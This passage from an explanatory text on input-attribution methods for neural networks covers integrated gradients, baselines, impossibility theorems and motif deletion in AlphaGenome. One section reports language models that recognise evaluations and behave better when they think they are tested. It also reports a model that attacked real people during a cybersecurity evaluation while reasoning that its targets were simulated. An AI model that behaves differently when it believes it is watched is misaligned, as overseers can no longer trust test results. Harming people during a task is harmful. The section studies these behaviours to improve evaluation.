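Plausible surroundings would have prevented this, because black pixels usually have black neighbours, and the outline would have disappeared. Realistic replacement uses a generative model, which has learned what inputs normally look like, to fill the gap. The researcher then averages the network's output over many fillings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, contrast this with using a fixed reference input *x′*. If *S* is the set of features the researcher keeps, the fixed reference gives

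*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x* for features in *S*, *x′* for the rest),

while realistic replacement gives

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X* matches *x* on *S*],

which is the average output over realistic inputs that share the kept features. The second formula avoids strange inputs, but it requires an estimate of what the missing features are likely to be, given all the others. That is hard for anything as complicated as a photograph.

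Even a perfect estimate can give a misleading explanation. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a picture contains a camera and 0 otherwise. Only 10 percent of all photographs contain a camera, but 90 percent of those with a lens cap do. If a researcher keeps only the lens cap and a generative model fills in the rest, 90 percent of the resulting pictures will contain a camera, so the average output will be 0.9, compared with 0.1 when the model generates the whole picture. The lens cap gets credit for the difference of 0.8, even though the network ignores lens caps.

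The opposite error occurs with the two elements. If a researcher removes the carbon number and keeps the oxygen number, which is 0, the only realistic replacement is a carbon number of 1. The generative model therefore restores the original value, and carbon seems not to matter even in the network that computes *c*. Realistic replacement measures how well a feature predicts the output in ordinary data, which can differ from how the network uses the feature.

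Hase and colleagues included this approach among their five methods, using a language model to suggest the missing words. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method's, and it required too much computation to use during Counterfactual Training. Natural fillings can also lower accuracy, so the low accuracy does not prove that the fillings were strange. For example, if "dull" replaces "wonderful" in "The film was wonderful", the sentence is still natural, but a network that now answers "negative" is marked wrong.

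Training on incomplete inputs avoids the need for a generative model, though it can lower performance by more than the 0.7 points in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Wäldchen and colleagues trained networks to play Connect Four while hiding the colours of some pieces. The network trained with full information won 91 percent of its games against the strongest setting of a search program. The network trained with up to half of the colours hidden won about 50 percent, and the one trained with up to all of them hidden won 33 percent. However, the network trained with up to half of the colours hidden predicted 39 of the 41 moves in a game between two perfect players, as many as the network trained with full information.

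Choosing edits that produce another ordinary input takes much less work, because it needs no new training and no generative model. For example, a chemist can often swap one atom for another and get a different possible molecule. The result shows only the effect of that swap, not how important the atom is compared with having no atom there.

### When a language model recognises a test

Even a fluent, realistic edit to a language model's prompt can make the prompt look like a test. If the model behaves differently in tests, its output may change for a reason unrelated to the feature the researcher meant to study.

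*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports on tests of new models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, that model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and also cites the report's example of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

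The suspicion was correct, since these were tests. But the 96 percent does not show how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, because it might raise the possibility just as often in ordinary conversations. The model may also consider the possibility without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own audit, which addressed that question more directly. The audit found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice. According to cheema, Anthropic reported little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

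A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task on which models often cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, from 34 to 7 percent, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line did not change the task, so an edit that merely makes a prompt look more like a test could have a similar effect.

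A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is about than on whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that telling an agent it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective shifted the rate substantially in one direction, and naming an incorrect one shifted it substantially in the other. Success rates for all six models studied were lower in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so test recognition does not always make a model look better.

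### What this does to edited prompts

In the medical questions described earlier, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender. If the swap made a question look like a test for bias, a model might answer more carefully, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of gender. Comparing the swap with a neutral rewording would not correct the mistake unless the rewording looked just as much like a test. The same problem could affect experiments that vary a scenario to find out why a model resists being shut down.

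If both versions look like tests, a study may underestimate or miss a real effect because the model is careful both times. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It measured bias with prompts that contained an artificial note about a donation, which raised the concern that models would take them for a test. When the prompts also said explicitly that they were part of an evaluation, the measured bias fell in almost all the models checked.

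Edits are least likely to look like a test when they swap one ordinary detail for another in a prompt from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that starts from real conversations, partly because models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated. The conversations have identifying details removed. Changing a name or a symptom in one of them adds few signs of a test, but outside researchers seldom have access to these conversations and often write their own scenarios. Edits that add something conspicuous, such as the donation note, are more likely to look like a test. The problem does not arise with Inception, which learned only to sort pictures.

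Researchers can also run the original and edited prompts with and without a statement that this is a test, preferably one that names the test's supposed objective. If the edit has the same effect either way, test recognition probably does not explain it. If the effect disappears when the statement is present, the edit may have worked only by making the prompt look like a test, or the statement may have led the model to mask a real tendency.

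A model's written reasoning can partly show whether it recognises an input as a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how changes to a scenario affected the odds that Claude 4.5 models would mention a test without prompting, and researchers could check any edit the same way. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test at the time.

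Activations may contain evidence that the text does not. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could partly separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models. This shows that the activations differ, but not that the difference affects the answer. Probing also requires access to the network's internals, which varying the inputs is meant to avoid.

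Undesirable behaviour still counts as evidence when a model suspects a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A harmful answer to an edited prompt is therefore more informative than a harmless one, which the model may have given only because it suspected a test.

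## Condensing many answers into scores for each feature

The fourth premise of the 2016 rationale is that researchers can condense the network's many responses to counterfactual inputs into a short summary without losing what they set out to learn.

Running the network on a dimmed photograph gives one score, which does not show which pixels produced it. Backpropagation also gives the gradient of that score with respect to each pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues first displayed these gradients as an animation, with one frame for each level of brightness. In the dim frames of a photograph of a camera, the pixels with the highest gradients lay on the camera. As the picture brightened, the region above the camera gained importance, but by then the gradients were close to zero.

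The researchers speculated that the animation reflects a loose procedure in which the network first makes a prediction from distinctive patterns and then refines it using weaker ones. But each frame comes from a separate run of the network at a different brightness, so the order of the frames does not show the order of steps within a run.

### Adding up the gradients

A shorter summary gives each feature a single score. Let *F* be the function the network computes, *x* the original input and *x′* the baseline. The scaling path consists of the inputs *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*), with α rising from 0 to 1. When α rises by a tiny amount *d*α, feature *i* changes by (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)*d*α, and this changes the output by that amount multiplied by the feature's gradient. Adding up these small effects along the whole path gives the feature's integrated gradient:

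scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) *d*α

In words, the score is the feature's average gradient along the path multiplied by the distance the feature travels.

The scores of all the features add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the outputs at the original input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and the proof is short. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

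*dF*/*d*α = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps, *m*.
2. Create the inputs *x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*) for *k* = 1, 2, …, *m*.
3. Run the network on each input and use backpropagation to find every feature's gradient.
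4. Average each feature's *m* gradients and multiply the result by *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). If they differ too much, increase *m*.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommended the final check in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network whose output varied less smoothly.

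The lens-and-viewfinder function *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) shows the procedure at work. The original input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and there are five steps:

| α | Input | Output | Gradient for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4, so each feature gets a score of 0.4. The scores add up to 0.8, but the output rises by 1, so five steps are too few. With 25 steps, 12 of the gradients are 1, so each score is 0.48 and the total is 0.96. The exact integrated gradients score is 0.5 for each feature, because the gradient is 1 for half the path. Using only the gradient at the original input would give each feature a score of 0, and so would deleting one feature at a time, because neither deletion changes the output.

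The proof requires the gradients to exist almost everywhere on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that this condition fails for max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1), because the function has no gradient where its two features are equal, and they are equal along the whole path. Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near-ties also cause trouble. The first feature gets all the credit at (1, 0.99) and the second gets it all at (0.99, 1), although the two inputs are almost the same.

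### The choice of baseline

Scores can only divide up the difference between two outputs, so calculating them requires choosing a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a function that always outputs the same number, say 5. No feature affects this output, so every feature should get a score of 0, but scores that divided up the output itself would have to add up to 5.

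Sarpong and Commey show how much the scores depend on the second input, the baseline, using the function *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second one changes. If the features are again a lens and a viewfinder, the first set of scores explains why the output is higher than for an empty picture, and the second explains why it is higher than for a lens alone. Neither set is wrong, but readers can't tell which comparison a heat map shows if it is printed without its baseline.

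A black baseline also gives a score of 0 to any pixel that is black in the original photograph, even if the network relies on it, because that pixel does not change along the path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. One remedy it mentions is to average the scores from a black baseline and a white one. Black pixels can then receive some credit, but the average mixes two different comparisons, one with a black image and one with a white image.

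### Different functions with the same scores

Adding up gradients also discards information from the queries. The three functions below all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and all give each feature an integrated gradient of 0.5.

| Function | Gradient for each feature along the path | Score for each feature | Output after deleting one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | 1 until α = 0.5, then 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
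| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first function either feature is enough, in the second each contributes half, and in the third both are necessary. A researcher needs to know which of these applies to predict whether the network would still recognise a camera without its viewfinder. The gradients along the path differ between the functions, and this difference disappears only when the researcher averages the gradients.

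Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that importance scores cannot represent a requirement that several features occur together. For example, a molecule might bind to its target only if it has certain atoms and also certain bonds between them. They considered this a limitation of scoring input features in general, not just of their method.

Other ways of dividing up the same difference are also reasonable. Economists faced the same problem when sharing a project's cost among its participants, and integrated gradients correspond to a cost-sharing rule from 1974 called Aumann–Shapley. Another rule, Shapley–Shubik, switches the features from their baseline values to their original values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, because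 it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

They tried to narrow the choice with axioms, properties that any good scoring method should have. Besides completeness, the axioms included a score of 0 for any feature the function does not depend on, and linearity, which means that a weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their scores. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy these axioms together with implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false if "path methods" means what it does in the theorem the claim relies on. That theorem comes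 from cost sharing, where a larger demand never lowers the total cost, whereas brightening a pixel can lower a network's output. The claim becomes true with an extra axiom, which says that no feature may get a negative score if no feature ever lowers the output on its way from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. These theorems show which method follows from a list of requirements, but not whether someone with a particular question about a photograph should want those requirements.

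If two features nearly always occur together, a network may learn to rely on either one or on both, and the scores will reflect whichever happened. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. Equally good models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next. This matters to a scientist who hopes to learn from a network which features are important in the world, but less to someone who wants to understand one fixed network, because a ranking can be right about that network even if it would change for another.

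### Two networks that compute the same function

Integrated gradients depend only on the gradients of the function *F*, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however different they are inside. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two such networks:

first network: ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

second network: ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

If *x*₁ is at least 1, subtracting 1 before or after the inner ReLU gives the same result. If *x*₁ is below 1, the sum inside the outer ReLU is never positive in either network, so both output 0. The networks therefore give the same output for every input.

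At (3, 1), both networks output 1. On the path from (0, 0), the output stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5, and after that the gradients are 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. So in both networks, the first feature's score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the second's is 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5.

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' scoring method, gives the two networks different scores. It passes credit backwards one unit at a time, using each unit's total change between the baseline and the input instead of its gradient. In the first network, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore passes back half of each change, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT passes back each change in full, and the scores are 2 and −1.

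Sundararajan and colleagues regard the disagreement as a defect. The same design can often compute the same function with different weights, and the random starting point of training may determine which weights it ends up with. If the aim is to divide credit for the output among the input features, the result should not depend on these chance differences in weights.

The differences between the two networks matter to someone who wants to know how each computes its output. The unit that receives *x*₁ switches on at 0 in the first network and at 1 in the second, and an engineer who planned to remove or edit that unit would need to know where it switches on. Integrated gradients cannot reveal this, however many steps the researcher uses. The 2017 paper acknowledges at the end that it has not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

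*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) later extended the same method to the inside of a network. It used the chain rule to divide each feature's score among the hidden units through which the feature affects the output. A unit's total share is called its conductance, and the conductances in any one layer add up to the same difference in output as before.

Conductance can distinguish networks that input scores cannot. In the one-unit version of *f*, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), the unit has a conductance of 1 at (1, 1). If neither feature is negative, another network can compute the same function with two units, as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The first unit has a conductance of 2, and the second has a conductance of −1 because it cancels the excess above the cap. Each input feature gets a score of 0.5 in both networks.

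Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception's filters, which are groups of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of a picture. For each of 100 photographs, they switched off filters in order of conductance until the label changed, which took an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484. This experiment intervenes inside the network, so it requires access to the network's layers. The 2016 proposal was designed to work without that access.

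### The 2016 tests

Completeness guarantees only that the scores have the right total, so a method could satisfy it and still credit the wrong pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues checked for this with the pixel-removal and bounding-box tests from the previous section, and integrated gradients did better in both than gradients computed at the original photograph. For the bounding-box test, they used only photographs in which the boxes covered less than two thirds of the picture, so that a method could not do well just because the boxes filled most of it.

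Both tests compared the method with gradients at the original photograph, which are a weak baseline because saturation makes them tiny and partly arbitrary. The researchers left out DeepLIFT and similar methods because they wanted to compare techniques that are easy to implement. The box test also assumes that the important pixels lie on the object, but for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly the method also highlighted the leaf, which may be useful context. The researchers also relied a good deal on looking at the results, which they admitted is subjective and open to cherry-picking.

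By 2017 they had lost confidence in such tests. They reported that no test they could think of could distinguish between three possible causes of a bad result: unnatural altered inputs, a network that behaves strangely and a poor scoring method. That is why they turned to axioms.

The language model provides an example small enough to inspect. Given "the shareholders claimed more", it predicted "than" with a probability of 0.5307. The scores for the four words were:

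| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradient | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
| Gradient at the original input | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

Integrated gradients give "more" a large score, which makes sense because "than" often follows it. The ordinary gradient for "more", by contrast, is slightly negative. The integrated gradients add up to 0.5322, very close to the predicted probability. This agreement shows that the researchers used enough steps and that the baseline output was near zero, but it doesn't show that 0.6609 is the right score for "more".

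The score of 0.6609 for "more" also doesn't measure how much the prediction depends on that word. Removing "more" cannot lower the probability by 0.66, because the probability is only 0.53. The score can exceed the whole probability because two other words have negative scores. Measuring the dependence would take another query with a different word in place of "more".

### The impossibility theorems

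People often draw this kind of conclusion from scores. In a study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of an inference that scores do not support in general.

The theorems cover every scoring method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

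Using a score can be treated as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly from its original value. The first hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the second that raising it lowers the output. The person must choose between them knowing only the network's scores. The test's specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are measured for the worst case among all the networks under consideration.

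The main theorem is that specificity can be no higher than 1 minus sensitivity. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, scoring 0.5 on each, and so does always giving the same answer. In the worst case, therefore, the scores are no better than those from guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the original input is 1, completeness alone fixes the score at *F*(1) − *F*(0), so every complete method gives the same score.

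| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Climbs to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Falls to 0.5 at 0.5, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |

The first two functions have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third behave identically near the original input, yet their scores are 1 and 0. Increasing a feature with a positive score can therefore lower the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still affect it.

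Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the original input and any score, some function has both. The function can bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input in whatever way produces that score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since the function can depend on just one of them. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of networks includes simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute. The ordinary gradient avoids the problem if the changes are small enough. In the table it is 1, −2 and 1, which correctly predicts the direction in every case.

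The theorem shows how little anyone can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies both conditions. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no scoring method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but this is inaccurate because integrated gradients satisfies both.

A worst case may be rare among networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed scores for 20 test examples per network. They used each score to judge whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output varies unusually strongly when the feature changes. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 copies of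 the example, with the feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range in either direction.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method did about as well as guessing on the image data.

These results are strong evidence against using integrated gradients to predict the effect of small changes, but weaker evidence against the 2016 proposal as a whole. In the image experiments each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a heat map to learn the effect of one pixel. Both questions also concern changes near the original input, while integrated gradients divide up the difference in output between that input and a distant baseline. For the second function in the table, a score of 1 correctly measures how much the output rose between 0 and 1,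 but it would be a mistake to use that score to predict the effect of a small change near the input.

### Asking a definite question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it as directly as possible. Suppose a hospital worries that its network uses a watermark on X-rays to predict disease. A score for the watermark would not settle whether it does, but staff can change the watermark and run the network again. The blacked-out camera photograph was a test of this kind, and it settled a question that the gradient map could not.

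They also calculate how many queries such a test needs. The test changes the feature at random by up to δ, *n* times, and looks for a change of at least ε in the output. If the output never changes faster than *L* times the feature, the probability of detecting a real effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

and the test never raises a false alarm. For a change of 1 percent in the output, a range of 5 percent for the feature and *L* = 1, each query has a 40 percent chance of success, so five queries find the effect about 92 percent of the time. For ten features that may act only in combination, the chance per query falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in ten thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 percent. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test all the pixels of a photograph in this way.

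The limit on how fast the output can change is essential, because without it a narrow spike could lie between any two queries. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this point about explanations in general in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the network might be computing. By this definition, neither a single gradient nor a single counterfactual explanation is informative if the network could be computing any differentiable function. A counterfactual explanation becomes informative when the function's rate of change has a known limit, and a gradient does when the function's curvature is limited as well. A developer can also report that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input instead of at one point. Direct queries therefore have an advantage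 over scores only when the question covers a limited range of inputs and the network's output does not change too abruptly within that range.

Researchers can also build a scoring method around a definite task. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for the internal components of language models by learning a ranking of them. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, leaves roughly the top *k* components alone and replaces the activations of the others with those from a counterfactual input. It then adjusts the ranking to keep the output as close as possible to the original behaviour. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the method optimises a stated goal instead of satisfying completeness. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, it scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The paper also proves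 that, on average, a single step of the simplest form of this training produces a variant of integrated gradients, so for this task integrated gradients are a first approximation that further training can improve.

Scores that take little compute are still useful for deciding which queries to run. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answered questions about pictures with 61.1 percent accuracy. Integrated gradients gave high scores to words such as "what" and "how" and often very low ones to nouns. This suggested that the network's answers depended little on what the questions were about, so the researchers tested it with altered questions. The network correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and it gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical".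 When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun that consistently had low scores, 75.6 percent of the originally correct answers stayed the same.

They also used the high-scoring words to write empty phrases, such as "in not a lot of words", and put them in front of the questions. Three such phrases together reduced accuracy to 19 percent. Three control phrases without high-scoring words, such as "tell me", reduced it only to 46.9 percent. The comparison shows that the high-scoring words had unusual influence on the network, although any added phrase lowered accuracy somewhat.

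Another of their tests shows why scores need this kind of follow-up. With no question at all, the network kept 44.3 percent of its original accuracy, because it could often guess the answer from the picture. It kept more than half with every word except "color" deleted from the questions, but that figure alone would overstate the word's importance.

Scores are also useful when the output is an amount to divide among the features, such as an insurance premium. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46 percent of the predicted activity, and all other pairs together for −3 percent. Because of completeness, these percentages can be read as shares of the difference from the baseline. A chemist who wants to know how changing one of those bonds would affect the prediction still has to run the network on the changed molecule.

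## The assumption that inputs are understandable to people

Every explanation that comes from varying inputs links a network's output to parts of its input, such as the atoms in a molecule or the pixels in a photograph. The fifth premise of the 2016 rationale is that people understand the input. If they don't, an explanation could be true but useless to them, even if all the other premises hold. Suppose a network receives 500 numbers from sensors in a factory, and nobody has recorded which sensor produces which number. Queries could show that halving number 212 changes the output from "safe" to "unsafe", but an engineer would learn hardly more from this than from hearing that the 212th weight in some layer is large.

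Sundararajan and colleagues give the premise half a sentence, in which they assume that the input is "human understandable". This could mean something modest or something much stronger:

- A person understands the original input, such as the photograph of the camera.
- A person understands each alteration, such as dimming the photograph or blacking out a corner of it.
- The network relies on distinctions that people notice, such as the shape of a lens.

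The paper states only that people understand the input itself, but some of its conclusions require more than that. It draws conclusions from half-strength words and molecules, and readers can't tell what those queries tested unless they know what half a word is. It also uses gradients to diagnose wrong labels. Inception labelled a photograph of a cricket as a mantis, and the pixels that mattered for "mantis" lay on the cricket, so the researchers suspected a fault in how the network recognises a mantis. Another misclassified photograph contained two objects, one for each label, and each label's gradients picked out the matching object, so they suspected that the network had recognised both but ranked them badly. Both diagnoses assume that a network responding to an object's pixels is responding to what a person sees there.

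### Photographs, sentences and molecules

Anyone can see what the camera photograph shows. Sentences are nearly as easy to understand, although a language model's units are not always words the reader knows. In one of the 2016 examples, the next unit in a news report about a trading halt was "ual", the airline group UAL in lower case. An earlier "ual" in the same passage received about two thirds of the total score. A reader who has never heard of the company can still follow this, because the same string appeared before.

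People need training to understand molecules. The chemists who reviewed the molecule network's scores recognised functional groups, which are sets of atoms that behave in characteristic ways. Someone without training in chemistry would see only coloured dots on a diagram. "Human understandable" therefore has to mean understandable to the people who will read the explanation.

The review is weak evidence that the scores were right. The paper gives no count of how many molecules the chemists recognised something in, and the chemists did not see scrambled scores for comparison. A chemist can also spot an aromatic ring in a drawing without any scores. Drug designers want to find the pharmacophore, the arrangement of features that makes a molecule act on its target. The researchers suggested, as a possible next step, looking for features that score highly across many active molecules.

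### DNA, one letter at a time

A biologist reading a DNA sequence knows which chemical each letter stands for, but a single letter is about as meaningful as a reading from one of the factory's unlabelled sensors. Letters become meaningful in motifs, which are short patterns that particular proteins bind to.

Researchers can find the motifs a network uses by changing every letter of a DNA sequence, one at a time, to each of the three alternatives. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) describes a network that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins in a cell. Its developers gave every position a loss score, the largest fall in predicted accessibility that any change there could cause, and a gain score, the largest rise. Positions with high loss scores marked known motifs, such as AP-1.

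Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, used the same technique on a much larger network from Google DeepMind. AlphaGenome takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 laboratory measurements for human cells, including how active each gene is. In one form of leukaemia, a mutation that replaces a C with ACG makes the gene *TAL1*, 7,500 letters away, more active. In the healthy sequence, no single change within 40 letters of that spot affected the network's prediction for *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the letters that mattered formed the binding motif of a protein called MYB, so a biologist could make use of the list of sensitive positions. The result also matched earlier laboratory findings.

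### Deleting eleven motifs

A researcher who already suspects a motif can delete all of it. In *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome*, Liang, Dziadowicz and colleagues (2026) did this at 11 places near the gene *TSC22D3* that resemble the binding motif of the protein C/EBPβ. At each place, they removed about a dozen letters, closed the gap and compared AlphaGenome's predictions of H3K27ac, a chemical mark found near active DNA, before and after the deletion.

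Any deletion changes the prediction a little, so the researchers also made 3,000 deletions of the same length at random places. They counted a motif as having an effect only if the change from deleting it fell outside the middle 95 percent of the changes from random deletions. Two motifs were activating, meaning that deleting either one lowered the predicted mark. One was repressive, and eight had no detectable effect. With 11 tests at this threshold, chance alone would flag about one motif in every two such studies, and the repressive result only just passed.

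They then compared the predictions with measurements from cells in which other researchers had disabled the gene for C/EBPβ. Five of the motifs lay in regions active enough to measure in untreated cells:

| Motif | Change in prediction when deleted | Role in AlphaGenome | Role in untreated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +16% | Repressive | Activating |
| 4 | +3% | None detected | Activating |
| 5 | −18% | Activating | Activating |
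| 7 | −17% | Activating | None detected |
| 8 | 0% | None detected | None detected |

AlphaGenome's results match those from the cells only for motifs 5 and 8. When a drug had stimulated the region, all 11 motifs appeared activating in the cells, but only those two were activating in AlphaGenome. The comparison is rough because the cells came from a different line than the one AlphaGenome models, and because disabling a gene removes its protein everywhere, not just at one motif. Liang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the mismatch at motif 3, that a repressive protein also binds there, but they proposed it after seeing the mismatch.

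AlphaGenome's prediction rose by 16 percent when motif 3 was missing, and this result about the network holds whatever happens in cells. But a motif is a unit from biology, and a biologist who reads that a motif is repressive will take it as a claim about biology. Readers have expectations about units that are meaningful to them, and a statement about the network alone may not meet those expectations.

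How closely a site matched the textbook pattern was also a poor predictor of whether AlphaGenome responded to it. The effect of the best-matching site narrowly missed the threshold for detection. The two activating sites matched so weakly that the search program would have left them out at its usual settings.

### Words at half strength

A reader can understand a text input and still not understand the altered versions of it. The scaling path shrinks a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. Halving a photograph's brightness produces a darker photograph, but halving the embedding for "more" may produce a list of numbers that doesn't represent any word, because only certain lists do.

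Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far such points lie from the nearest real word in three language models trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. They also built a path that stays closer to real words. From the current point, their program picks a nearby real word. If any of that word's numbers don't lie between the current values and the baseline, the program moves them to keep the path heading in one direction. It then repeats the process from the new word.

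| Model | Average distance on straight path | Shortest average distance on new paths |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.344 | 0.227 |
| RoBERTa | 0.669 | 0.439 |
| BERT | 0.302 | 0.173 |

The distances have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparing paths within a model. By Sanyal and Ren's measures, the new paths also gave better explanations in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. One of those measures replaces the highest-scoring words with zeros. Hase and colleagues found that BERT-like models handle this edit badly, so part of the improvement may be hard to interpret.

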